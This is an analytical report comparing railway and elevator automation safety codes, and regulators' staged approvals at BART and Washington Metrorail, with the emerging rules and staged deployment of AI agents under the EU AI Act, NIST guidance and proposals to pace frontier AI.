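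| Function | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure a safe route | Staff (system controls the points) | System | System | System | System |
| Keep trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Keep to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
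| Avoid hitting obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Avoid hitting people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Control the doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
| Prevent injuries between cars or at the platform edge | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
| Check that it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
| Put the train into or out of service | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
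| Supervise the train's condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and handle emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-room staff or both |

The regulator's copy of the table assigns acceleration and braking on a grade 2 train to staff, which looks wrong because the train drives itself between stations. A note under the table may explain the entry. It allows equipment to do work for which staff remain responsible, so a driver can be answerable for braking that a computer does.

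The largest change comes between grades 2 and 3, when the driver leaves the cab and the system has to watch the track. At grade 4, the table lists only control room staff, and only for emergencies.

The table assigns duties but sets no standard for doing them, and it omits some of a driver's work. The Office of Rail and Road adds that drivers notice damaged track and severe weather, and that onboard staff respond to how passengers behave. A railway that removes these workers should consider other ways to do this work, such as cameras and detectors.

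The regulator's standard is that when equipment replaces people, safety should be "at least as good as" it was when people did the work. This is hard to apply because the principles give no figure for how safe human drivers are, and nobody counts the collisions that drivers prevent. A railway can estimate the difference in safety as part of the risk assessment that British law already requires. An inspector on a platform needs more definite criteria, and most of the document consists of conditions that a train either meets or does not.

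### One departure from a platform

Suppose a train with no staff on board stops at a busy station. Its doors stay shut until equipment confirms that the train is in the right place, stationary, with its brakes on. Passengers get on and off, and as the doors begin to close, a bag strap gets caught.

When a door is obstructed, the doors must stop closing and open again. The train may repeat this up to a limit the railway sets in advance. After that, an alarm alerts the control room and the doors stay open until an authorised person resets them. Before the train can leave, that person must record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue. While a door is obstructed, the train must be impossible to move, either automatically or by a person.

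Someone pulls the strap free, the controller resets the doors, and they close. The signalling system then gives the train permission to leave, but the train's operating system must also receive a positive signal that no emergency alarm is outstanding and that every door is closed, secured and clear. Obstacle detectors must have found nothing in the gap beside the platform or on the track ahead. If a broken sensor sends nothing, the train stays where it is, because the system does not treat a missing signal as proof of safety.

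The detectors beside the platform must keep working until the last carriage has left. If they find something, the train brakes hard and an alarm sounds in the control room. No other train may enter the platform until a competent person has identified and recorded the reason.

A passenger's alarm also stops the train while any part of it is still at the platform. Once the train is clear of the station, the Office of Rail and Road says controllers should send it on to the next suitable place where emergency services can reach it. Stopping in a tunnel would leave the train in a known state, but it may not be safe if a passenger is sick.

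The written reasons preserve the part of the driver's job that machinery cannot do, by making an identifiable person answerable for each restart, much as the elevator operator's licence did for each trip. Claude Code also refers repeated blocks to a person, but that person is whoever happens to be using it.

### What the rule-writers had to work with

The people who wrote these rules already knew how passengers and workers got hurt, because coroners had recorded the deaths at elevator doors and railways had investigated collisions for decades. They could also define safety as something to measure or prove, such as a distance of 4 inches at an elevator door or a train with its brakes on. The machines also changed slowly. Elevator World reports that when the committee revised the elevator code in 1925, it carried over 95 of the 99 rules from 1921.

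The British principles are vaguer where the technology is less settled. Trains may not move until their doors are "proved" closed, with no exceptions for cost. But they have to detect obstacles on the open line only where safety requires it and "so far as is reasonably practicable". The principles give no exact detection distance and state only that it should increase with the train's speed.

AI agents meet some of these conditions better than others. A tester can measure whether a sandbox contains an agent, but nobody has a way to measure whether the agent did what its user meant. New models also arrive every few months.

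### The rules for AI agents in late 2026

The most ambitious law is the European Union's AI Act. It classifies AI systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capability, so the rules for an agent depend on its job and on the model inside it. The Act relies on standards much as American states do when they adopt A17. Lawmakers set the requirements, standards bodies write the technical detail, and authorities presume that a company that follows a "harmonised" standard complies with the matching part of the law.

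The technical standards for high-risk AI systems are late. The European Commission asked for them in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extension to that August. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies writing the standards, then asked a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

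By October the European Union had published its first harmonised standard for AI, EN 18286:2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work on AI systems, and does not specify what an agent may do. The other standards were still in development.

Lawmakers have meanwhile delayed parts of the Act, partly because of the missing standards. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

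The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission can enforce them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. But the Commission has not even requested harmonised standards for these models. It points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not give them the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards would.

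One part of that code resembles the railway table. It requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These are roles within a company, whereas the railway table lists physical tasks such as controlling the doors. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret this part of the code and includes a detailed checklist.

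American work on agents is voluntary and at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, launched a programme on how agents connect with other systems, prove their identity and stay secure, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). In October Booth was still setting out principles for identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In November NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary for attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December.

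The closest American counterpart to a code is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written by NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. Although the title refers to super intelligence, the agencies' definition of an agent covers any generative model with software that lets it take actions towards a goal.

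The table below takes five clauses from that document and, in the last row, the European code's clause on responsibilities.

| Clause | What a tester could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit network access to a strict list of approved destinations "where possible" | Whether the agent can reach a site that is not on the list | When a list is not possible |
| Build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly | The time between the order and the stop | How fast is fast enough |
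| Give the agent only the access its tasks need | Which files, accounts and tools it can use | What the tasks need |
| Tell the agent clearly what its task includes and excludes | Whether written instructions exist | Whether they are clear enough |
| Follow good engineering practices | Very little | Which practices, and who judges them |
| Allocate four responsibilities for risk | Whether the company has named people for them | Whether those people do the work |

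The first clause is close to an interlock rule, the second would be a proper test if it included a number, and the rest depend on judgement.

The agencies' definition of an incident has the same weakness. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies. Honest inspectors who can agree about a 4-inch gap might easily disagree about an implicit policy. The agencies also leave a common severity scale to future work.

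The practice for restarting AI agents is closer to older codes, though companies don't have to follow it. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to verify and strengthen an agent's containment after an incident, before it resumes activity. In New York, a broken elevator cannot return to service until the commissioner allows it, and in Britain a train cannot restart until an authorised person has given written reasons.

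Companies can also follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* discusses alongside the new European standard. Both standards cover how an organisation is run. This is worth checking, but a comparable elevator inspection would cover the company's filing system and leave the safety of the doors to the company.

### Writing codes early or late

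New York shows that people can die when a city is slow to require interlocks. By the time of the Bureau of Standards survey in 1918 and 1919, interlocks in Philadelphia had been working for 15 years or more. New York City still did not require them, and only 7.5 percent of landings in the uptown blocks that inspectors visited had any interlock or contact. About 60 people a year were dying on Manhattan's elevators, most of them at the doors. Interlocks would not have saved them all, since the count includes workers and freight elevators, and interlocks break. But Philadelphia required interlocks on passenger elevators, and only one passenger died on such an elevator there in 1918.

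Without a law requiring it, owners of the large office buildings in downtown Manhattan had protected more than a third of their landings, and only two of the 1,926 devices were out of order. The voluntary approach worked best where owners could pay for good equipment and maintenance. AI agents will probably follow the same pattern, with large developers adopting the American practices and smaller deployers never hearing of them.

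Writing rules too early also causes problems. New York based its elevator speed limit on what an operator could do in 1911, and the builders of the Empire State Building had to plan around it. Much later, manufacturers who wanted to hang cars from coated belts or synthetic ropes had to ask for local exemptions, because A17 was written for ordinary steel rope.

Adam Leon Smith makes a similar objection to the European project on his blog, arguing that the regulator is asking for standards in areas where there is no state of the art to write down. A committee in that position may standardise whatever its members already do, so it matters who the members are. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman asked the Commission in November 2026 for more openness about how the standards are developed.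 The complainant in that case had also questioned the range of experts on the committee.

Postponement does not resolve Smith's objection, because more time alone does not produce a state of the art. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the delay only gave the EU more time without fixing this.

The elevator rules suggest that safety codes can be written early without tying them so closely to current technology. The speed limit became outdated because it depended on how people controlled the car at the time, while the door rule remained useful because it specified only a result, that the car could not start in normal use until the door was locked. Oakes and Dickinson left the method open, allowing mechanical, electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic connections, and warned that rules should not hinder new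 designs. California revised its orders within 18 months of issuing them.

Some rules for AI agents could already take this form. A regulator could require that an agent testing software be unable to reach the passwords to a live database, without specifying the model or how the sandbox works. Such a rule would still apply after several generations of models. It would not prevent harm from an agent that has legitimate access and misunderstands its instructions, and the case for waiting to write rules is much stronger there.

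Rules that specify results also need people who can test for those results. The performance-based elevator code that ASME and its Canadian counterpart issued in 2007 let manufacturers use new designs that were as safe as the old rules required. But an accredited outside organisation had to validate each design, because simple measurements aren't enough to compare an unfamiliar belt with a steel rope.

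## How regulators let trains run with less human control in San Francisco and Washington

Even with a safety code, someone has to decide when a particular machine is ready to run with fewer people watching it. Two American regulators, neither of which runs trains, made that decision for rail systems and left detailed files. The California Public Utilities Commission oversaw the safety of BART, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system around San Francisco, from before its opening in 1972. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission oversaw the return of automatic driving to Washington's Metrorail in 2024 and 2025.

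### A system that could lose a train

BART's equipment detected trains on about 1,500 blocks of track and sent each train speed commands through the rails. On clear track the command might be 80 miles an hour. In the blocks behind another train, it fell in steps, for example to 50, 36, 18 and then zero.

Tests in July and August 1972 showed that the equipment could fail to detect a car without power, and sometimes a two-car train. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 91846*, issued in 1980, when the system failed to detect a train, the blocks behind it returned to their clear-track speeds, and the next train could run into it.

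Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission thought that BART had not tested the brakes and several other systems enough, and they advised against fully automatic running, according to the commission's *Decision No. 83339*, from 1974. On 31 August 1972 the commission let BART open on condition that a trained operator sat at the controls of every train, with supervisors at key stations as a backup.

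The supervisors kept the trains apart by talking to each other. Suppose stations A, B, C and D are in order along the line, with one train at A and another ahead of it at C. The supervisor at A holds the first train until a colleague reports that the second has left C. The first train may then go to B, where it must wait until the second has left D. BART needed this much space because trains had sometimes run through stations where they should have stopped.

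Over the next eight years, the commission let BART replace the supervisors and run its trains closer together. Each train still had an operator at every stage.

| Permission | What kept trains apart | Shortest gap between trains |
|---|---|---|
| August 1972 | Supervisors, two stations apart | About 10 minutes |
| February to May 1974 | Central computer, two stations apart | About 10 minutes |
| July to September 1974 | Central computer, one station apart | About 5 minutes as planned, 7 in practice |
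| June 1980 | Computers at 26 stations, block by block | About half the previous gap |

The first serious failure, which did not involve lost trains, came on 2 October 1972, three weeks after the opening. A train ran off the end of the line at Fremont and came to rest partly in the station's parking lot, despite the rule requiring an operator on board. *Reliability Improvement of BART Vehicle Train Control* (Turner, 1978) describes it as an unsafe failure of car 143, which led the manufacturer, Westinghouse, to modify the trains' control equipment.

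In April 1973 the commission ordered BART to change the speed commands on the approach to Fremont and put up speed signs. Operators had to stop any train that exceeded the posted speed and test the stop button whenever a train entered service. The signs let operators notice a wrong speed command without relying on the equipment that issued it.

### Replacing the supervisors

BART replaced the supervisors with a program in its central computer. The program stored each train's last known position, so if a train was no longer detected, the one behind it was still held back. In October 1973 BART began running the program on the Concord line alongside the supervisors' procedure. Four months later the commission let BART drop the procedure on that line, and it did the same for the other lines in April and May 1974, after they had their own trials. The computer had to print every train's arrival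 and departure times for the commission to review.

BART then asked to cut the separation to one station so it could run trains every five minutes through the tube under San Francisco Bay. Under the original plan, a train that ran through a station would no longer have had an empty station ahead where it could try again to stop, and controllers at headquarters would have had less time to react.

The outside check came from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, part of the University of California, which was advising a committee of the state senate. Its engineers worked through what would happen if each part of the system failed. They wanted the new arrangement to be at least as safe as the old one, and if the computer's protection failed, trains still had to have the basic automatic system to fall back on. They asked for two additions:

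- The program would hold a train at the platform if the one ahead had run through a station, or if the equipment had not positively detected it leaving.
- A separate circuit, independent of the central computer, would command zero speed on the track beyond any station that a train had run through.

BART adopted both, and in July 1974 the commission allowed one-station separation on the existing lines but withheld permission for the tube. Nobody opposed BART's request at that month's hearings, and the laboratory and the commission's staff were satisfied with the tests so far. But BART had never run the system with all 36 trains it planned to use, so the laboratory and the staff asked for that test before the commission decided.

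BART ran it on Saturday 3 August 1974, and the staff and the laboratory each filed a report. The computer kept the trains apart. Four potentially unsafe situations arose, all because employees had broken operating rules.

Besides more training, the commission required changes to equipment and procedures so that mistakes would matter less. For example, trains waiting in certain zones had been receiving an automatic signal to depart. BART had to remove the signal or bring the zones under the computer's protection, so that a train could no longer leave at the wrong time just because nobody had intervened. BART also had to fix a display that often showed trains in the tube when there were none. Under those conditions, service through the tube could begin on 16 September.

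### The 1980 decision on closer running

One-station separation worked, but it was slow, and several times a year both central computers failed and every train had to stop at the next station. In December 1977 BART applied to rely instead on two small computers at each of 26 stations, which tracked trains from block to block. If both computers at a station failed, nearby trains would slow to 27 miles an hour.

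The commission held 51 days of hearings, which included evidence about brakes. BART's designers had assumed that a train could slow by 2.7 miles an hour every second, but wet trains could not, and the lowest rate in the tests was 1.73. BART reprogrammed about 10,000 speed commands using a rate of 1.2 for outdoor track and 1.6 for most covered track. At 27 miles an hour, the change from 2.7 to 1.2 lengthens the assumed stopping distance from about 200 feet to about 445. The wide gaps between trains had masked the error since 1974.

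The new computers had been running in the background since 1975 while the old system stayed in control. BART also held six full-scale demonstrations in early 1978, with trains three minutes apart. In one, trains stopped closer together than the rules allowed. They all stopped safely, but BART investigated and changed the system.

BART and the commission's staff disagreed most about what to record after the change. BART proposed to film the computers' display panels for the first 48 hours, and later for at least ten hours at any station with a suspected violation. The staff wanted continuous recording everywhere. They argued that as faults became rarer, one might take weeks to recur and might appear at another station. Without a record, the commission would have to choose between closing the system, going back to the old one and letting passengers take the risk.

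Turner's account of BART's repairs supports the staff. In 1975, technicians could find nothing wrong half the time after control equipment on the trains failed in service.

Continuous recording was expensive, and BART thought it was excessive. The version that BART could install soonest needed 30 more employees and $1.1 million a year. The commission calculated that using that version for a year, followed by a cheaper permanent system for ten years, would cost 1.1 cents per passenger trip. It ordered BART to use the first version for the year and asked it to report after nine months on whether the recordings were worth the money.

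A fire in the tube in January 1979 had meanwhile exposed another danger, because shorter gaps between trains could put more people underground at once. BART's safety director argued that more frequent trains would be less crowded, but conceded under questioning that evacuation plans have to assume the worst case. The fullest train on record had carried 1,650 people, so six such trains in one bore of the tube would hold 9,900, compared with 3,300 under the old system. The commission therefore allowed no more than four trains in a bore while BART replaced its flammable seats.

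The rest of the order was just as gradual. BART had to run at least six stations in a central area under the new system for 30 days before going further. It had to stay at 36 trains for the first 30 days and report on the central computer's capacity before running more than 43. It also had to keep the old system ready to restore until the new one had worked everywhere for 90 days.

The commission admitted that no formula could determine whether all this was safe enough and that it had to rely on judgement. It named Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory among the independent experts who supported the change. But the laboratory's staff had worked on BART's task force between 1975 and 1977, and Turner's paper lists BART as a client. That work concerned equipment on the trains, not the new computers, so it doesn't discredit the laboratory's opinion. Still, compared with 1974, the laboratory was less independent,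 and the commission's own staff now provided the more reliable check.

### Fort Totten and the return of automatic driving

Washington's metro could drive its trains automatically from its opening in 1976. In June 2009 it had the kind of collision that California had been guarding against. Near Fort Totten, on the Red Line, the detection equipment failed to register a stopped train, so the control system treated the track as clear and sent the next train a normal speed command. That train's driving equipment correctly carried out the command, and the operator in the cab could not stop in time. The collision killed nine people and injured 80, according to The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper.

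The metro responded by switching off automatic driving, although that part had worked, and operators drove the trains for the next 15 years. Manual driving may still have helped, since a person who is driving has more reason to look ahead than one who is supervising. But drivers depended on the same detection equipment for their speed commands, so only repairs to that equipment could remove the original fault.

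In 2009 the Washington metro answered to a committee that Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia had set up by memorandum. A federal law of 2012 required states to have legally and financially independent oversight agencies, and the three governments created the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission. Its powers include suspending service, removing equipment and issuing fines, according to its *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026). In 2021 the commission took the metro's newest series of railcars out of service after a derailment.

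On 9 December 2024 the commission allowed automatic driving to return, but only on the Red Line. By late January trains had overrun their stopping points at stations 133 times, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). A train that goes too far can hit people working on the track, and its passengers may be unable to escape onto the platform in an emergency.

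The metro suspected two buttons, one that stopped the automatic system and one that cancelled a station stop. On 31 December it told operators to press the first only in certain conditions and never to press the second. A commission inspector turned up unannounced at a training class in February and confirmed that the instructors were teaching the new rule.

That inspection could show that operators had heard the rule, but not that the rule worked. The GW Hatchet reported that by April the Red Line had had about 220 overruns, compared with 144 on the whole network in all of 2023. If the two Red Line counts are comparable, the pace had fallen from about 19 a week to fewer than ten, which was still far above the 2023 rate.

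In early April the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission refused to let the metro extend automatic driving to any other line. According to the commission's *Minutes* (2025), the metro first had to show that it had disabled the cancel button or had scheduled the change. Disabling the button would turn a rule for operators into something close to an interlock. The metro also had to schedule checks of a software update, prepare to test whether staff across the network were following the rules, show that it was protecting track workers, and analyse past overruns.

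The Green and Yellow lines followed in May, after the commission verified that substantial work on the problem was under way. In their first ten days, they had 37 percent fewer overruns than the Red Line had at the same stage. In June the metro extended automatic driving to the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, the last lines without it, and overruns increased again.

The commission arguably gave way too soon, since the trial lasted only ten days and its results did not hold on the next lines. But an overrun is much less dangerous than a collision, every train still has an operator who watches the track and works the doors, and the metro returns to manual driving in bad weather or when people are on the track. The commission also continued its oversight, and after each overrun the metro downloads data from the train to find out whether the train, the trackside equipment or the operator caused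 it.

### Permission in stages for AI agents

Regulators in both cities gave permission in small steps, such as one line, six stations or four trains in a tunnel. Each step produced evidence for judging the next, and the railway could return to the old method if the new one worked poorly. The railways proposed the changes and ran most of the tests, but regulators, who gained nothing from faster trains or lower wages, decided whether the results were good enough.

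With AI agents, the developer usually makes that decision about its own model. Outside groups review some developers' safety claims but cannot stop a release. Some American politicians prefer this arrangement. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that AI companies, not Congress, must make AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

A deployer could copy the railways' method without waiting for a law. Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to issue refunds. For the first month, the agent only recommends decisions, and the shop compares them with the ones its employees make independently. The agent then handles refunds below $50 in one region, with employees ready to take the work back. The shop raises the limit only if someone outside the department that saves on wages judges the results to be good. It records everything the agent does from the start,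 because a rare mistake may not happen again while anyone is looking for it.

The method has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, BART's computers ran in the background for five years before anyone relied on them, whereas a developer may replace the model inside an agent within months, which makes the old test results less useful. The volume of an agent's work partly makes up for the shorter time, since it can handle thousands of refunds in a week. Second, developers cannot reverse some steps. BART could go back to one-station separation overnight, but a developer that has used a new model to help build the next one cannot undo the new model's contribution.

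### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to slow that last kind of step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of development. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

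The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That power would resemble the Washington commission's right to keep automatic trains off a line.

Anthropic has begun a shorter wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Both delays are voluntary, so Anthropic can end them at any time, whereas BART could not cancel the limit of four trains.

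David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control, for instance by burdening their smaller rivals. In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and he argued that this fixed threshold would eventually apply to much of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

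Other critics object for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject, from September. He agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude followed once AI began to improve itself rapidly, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits.

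BART's history is partial evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. In 1980, BART also drafted the order it wanted, but the commission's staff drafted another, and the commission compared the two and mostly sided with its staff. A company's self-interest does less damage when the regulator has staff who can write a competing draft.

But BART had no rivals, so the conditions on its trains could not put a competitor out of business. Sacks's objection to a fixed computing threshold is therefore serious, because more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. The objection is weaker against a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier, because that would mostly burden the leading companies, including Anthropic.

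A regulator would also need quick access to information. In 2024 the Washington commission asked the metro for documents on its employees' fitness for duty, and the metro refused. The commission issued a subpoena that April. A judge ruled in its favour 20 months later, in December 2025, and the metro filed objections. A 90-day waiting period would have ended long before the ruling. This is a good argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies before any dispute begins.

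## What accident and outage reports show about missing tasks and remote monitoring

The regulators in San Francisco and Washington could set conditions only for dangers someone had anticipated. Accident investigators start with an injury or a failure, and several times they traced it to a task that operators used to do and that nobody had reassigned to a machine or another person.

Accident and outage reports are biased evidence because they cover only failures. The driverless line in Yokohama discussed below had been running for 25 years before the accident that prompted an investigation. A report can show that a task was missing, but not how often the machines worked or how often the human operators before them failed.

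### The elevator that stopped at a burning floor

One New York Plaza, a 50-storey office tower in Manhattan, was almost new when it caught fire on 5 August 1970. Three secretaries smelled smoke at 5:45 p.m. and did nothing, according to Fire Engineering's *High-Rise Firefighting Lessons Learned*. A guard noticed smoke five minutes later, but nobody set off the alarm until 5:59, and the alarm was not connected to a monitoring station outside the building.

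Three men took an elevator from the ground floor to warn people on the upper floors. It stopped at the 33rd floor, which was on fire, and got stuck there. Smoke and flames entered the car while the men lay on its floor. Two died, and firefighters freed the third about two hours later, barely alive. *Brandverlauf in einem Bürohochhaus* (Jaenke, 1972) draws on an account by an official of New York's fire insurers, which does not establish whether the doors had jammed or the controls had failed.

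Fire Engineering reports that another car also went to the fire floor, carrying two employees who had taken firefighters to the 32nd floor and then pressed the button for the lobby. They managed to shut the doors and got out at the 36th floor, where firefighters revived them.

The call buttons on the landings were the likely cause, because they responded to heat. Great Big City's *August 5, 1970 in New York history*, a page on a local history site, blames them outright. But an elevator with ordinary buttons could have done the same thing. Sumka, in *Presently, Elevators Are Not Safe in Fire Emergencies*, lists the ways a fire can draw an automatic car:

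- A passenger presses the button for the burning floor without knowing about the fire.
- People on that floor press the call button as they try to leave.
- Heat melts a button or its wiring, which has the same effect as a call.
- The car happens to reverse there, because that floor is the highest or lowest with a call.

Automatic elevators used light beams, in place of an attendant, to keep the doors from hitting passengers. Bukowski's *Status of the Use of Elevators in Fires* explains that smoke could block these beams. In a fire, the doors might then open and not close again, holding the car where it was most dangerous.

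In an elevator with an operator, the operator decided which calls to answer. In New York's Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911, the operators Joseph Zito and Gasper Mortillalo took their open cages past the flames seven or eight times and brought out about 150 women. In 1974, a fire in the Joelma Building in São Paulo killed 179 of the 601 people inside, but about 300 of the survivors escaped by elevator. Sumka, an engineer at Westinghouse's elevator company, credits the operators, who ran the cars straight to the floors where people needed them, and luck, because the power stayed on.

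Avoiding a burning floor was such an obvious part of the operator's job that the designers of automatic elevators had provided no substitute for it. Engineers on the national code committee had begun to notice this omission before the New York fire, and they put guidance on fires in an appendix in 1969. By then, office buildings had been using elevators without operators for almost 20 years.

### How recall works

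A second fire followed four months later at 919 Third Avenue, according to Fire Engineering's *Compartmentation vs. Sprinklers*. The two fires killed five people, and the mayor appointed a committee on fire safety in tall buildings. Its report led to New York City's *Local Law No. 5* (1973), which required tall office buildings to have a fire detector in the ceiling above the call button on every elevator landing. The detector had to be either an ionization device, which senses combustion products, or a smoke detector combined with a heat sensor.

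Suppose that a car full of passengers is passing the 20th floor on its way up when a detector on the 33rd floor goes off. Under the law, this happens:

1. The detector's signal cancels all the car's stops.
2. The car halts at the next landing and reverses without opening its doors.
3. It goes straight to the street floor, opens its doors for between eight seconds and a minute, and closes them.
4. A firefighter with a key can then switch the car to manual control. It responds only to the person inside, and its doors open only while that person presses a button. If the firefighter lets go too early, they close again.

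Recall also disables any door-reopening device that smoke or heat could affect. It doesn't disable the safety circuits, so the car still can't move with a door open. But the first national rule, also from 1973, included a switch that let firefighters bring a car down with its doors open, according to ASME's *Guide for Emergency Personnel* (2015). The committee removed the switch in its next supplement, and the guide advises owners who still have one to disconnect it because it is dangerous.

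New York required people as well as equipment. Buildings taller than 150 feet had to have someone "competent to operate the elevator" available to the fire department day and night, even if all their elevators were automatic. Large office buildings also needed a city-certified fire safety director, who directed evacuations from a command station in the lobby and, in the taller buildings, could speak to people in the elevators. The city had therefore brought back a qualified, identifiable person for emergencies, a generation after owners began to dismiss their operators.

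Applying the rule to existing buildings took much longer than writing it. Lawsuits over the law lasted until December 1978 (Razza and Grill, 2005, *Amendments to the Fire Protection and Life Safety Provisions*). The city had originally given owners three years to provide elevators for firefighters, but it extended the deadline to September 1981, 11 years after the fire.

Under the rule, recall could also deliver passengers to a fire in the lobby. The national code did not add a second destination for that case until 1981.

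A death in a 1988 office building fire in Los Angeles showed that people could still defeat recall. An investigator found three elevators with their "independent service" switches on, a setting that takes a car out of the automatic system. The Los Angeles Times' *Fire Death in Elevator Laid to Human Error* also quotes an Otis manager, who said that the whole safety system had worked perfectly in a test a few weeks earlier. A maintenance worker remembered pressing a call button after the fire had started and seeing an elevator arrive. The system could have worked in the test but not in the fire, because a test of the equipment doesn't predict how people will leave the switches.

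Recall replaces only half of what Zito and Mortillalo did, because it keeps the car away from the fire but leaves everyone upstairs to walk. That was a reasonable choice in 1973, when nobody could guarantee a car's power or keep water out of its circuits, but it's hard on people who can't use stairs. By 2009 the main American building codes included rules for evacuation elevators but did not require any building to have them. Bukowski, who worked on the subject at NIST, describes a plan for these elevators to first empty the burning floor and the two floors on either side of it. They would need smoke-proof lobbies, protected power and protection from water. An operator at the Joelma Building worked without any of these protections until smoke and heat put the elevators out of service.

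### The train that left in the wrong direction

The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama has no staff on its trains. On the evening of 1 June 2019, a train was due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus for Namiki-Chuo station. It set off backwards instead and hit the buffer at the end of the track. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The operating company said the next day that data had passed normally between the control system and the train. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the system had sent the train a command to change direction and that the train had sent back a signal confirming the change. These statements were true, and the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) explains why this exchange of signals did not prevent the accident.

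Two cables carried the signals that set which way the motors turned, one for each direction. Workers at the factory had left a poorly protected bundle of cables touching a steel rail inside an equipment compartment, and nobody had inspected the finished wiring. Vibration slowly wore through the insulation of the outbound cable. The cable broke during an outbound trip, 30 to 60 minutes before the accident.

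Nothing happened at first, because the motor controller was designed to remember the last direction it had received. The train finished its outbound trip on that memory. It then returned to Shin-Sugita normally, because the inbound cable still worked. The sequence at the terminus was as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:14:40 | Equipment at the station orders the train to run outbound |
| 20:14:41 | The train confirms the outbound direction |
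| 20:14:55 | The station equipment orders the train to depart |
| 20:14:57 | The train starts moving, inbound |
| 20:15:05 | It reaches 25 kilometres an hour and hits the buffer |
| 20:15:06 | It stops |

The confirmation came from a different wire, which selected the driving desk at the front of the train. That wire worked, so the station equipment recorded the direction as outbound. The motors received no signal from either direction cable, so they used the stored direction, which was inbound. Working driving equipment had also acted on false information from another part of the system at Fort Totten.

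Speed control, the last safeguard, did not stop the train either, because it was travelling at 25 kilometres an hour under a limit of 40. The line had a stricter limit for trains that overran the terminus, but the antenna in use was at the far end of the train and had not reached that section of track when the train hit the buffer. Nothing on board could detect this kind of backward movement. The buffer was built for a braking train travelling at no more than 10 kilometres an hour.

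Two dispatchers were watching the line from a control room but received no alarm before the train departed. They learned of the accident from a display showing that the emergency brake had come on, a passenger who pressed the call button, and station staff. They stopped every train and, two minutes after the crash, asked the station to arrange an ambulance. The control room responded to the accident quite well, but it had no chance of preventing the collision, which took eight seconds from start to finish.

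A driver might have prevented the accident. If the train accelerated steadily, it had gone only about four metres after three seconds, with some 20 metres still to run. Someone in the cab would have felt at once that the train was moving the wrong way. Railways didn't need to list noticing this as a duty while trains had drivers, and the international table of functions for automated trains does not list it separately.

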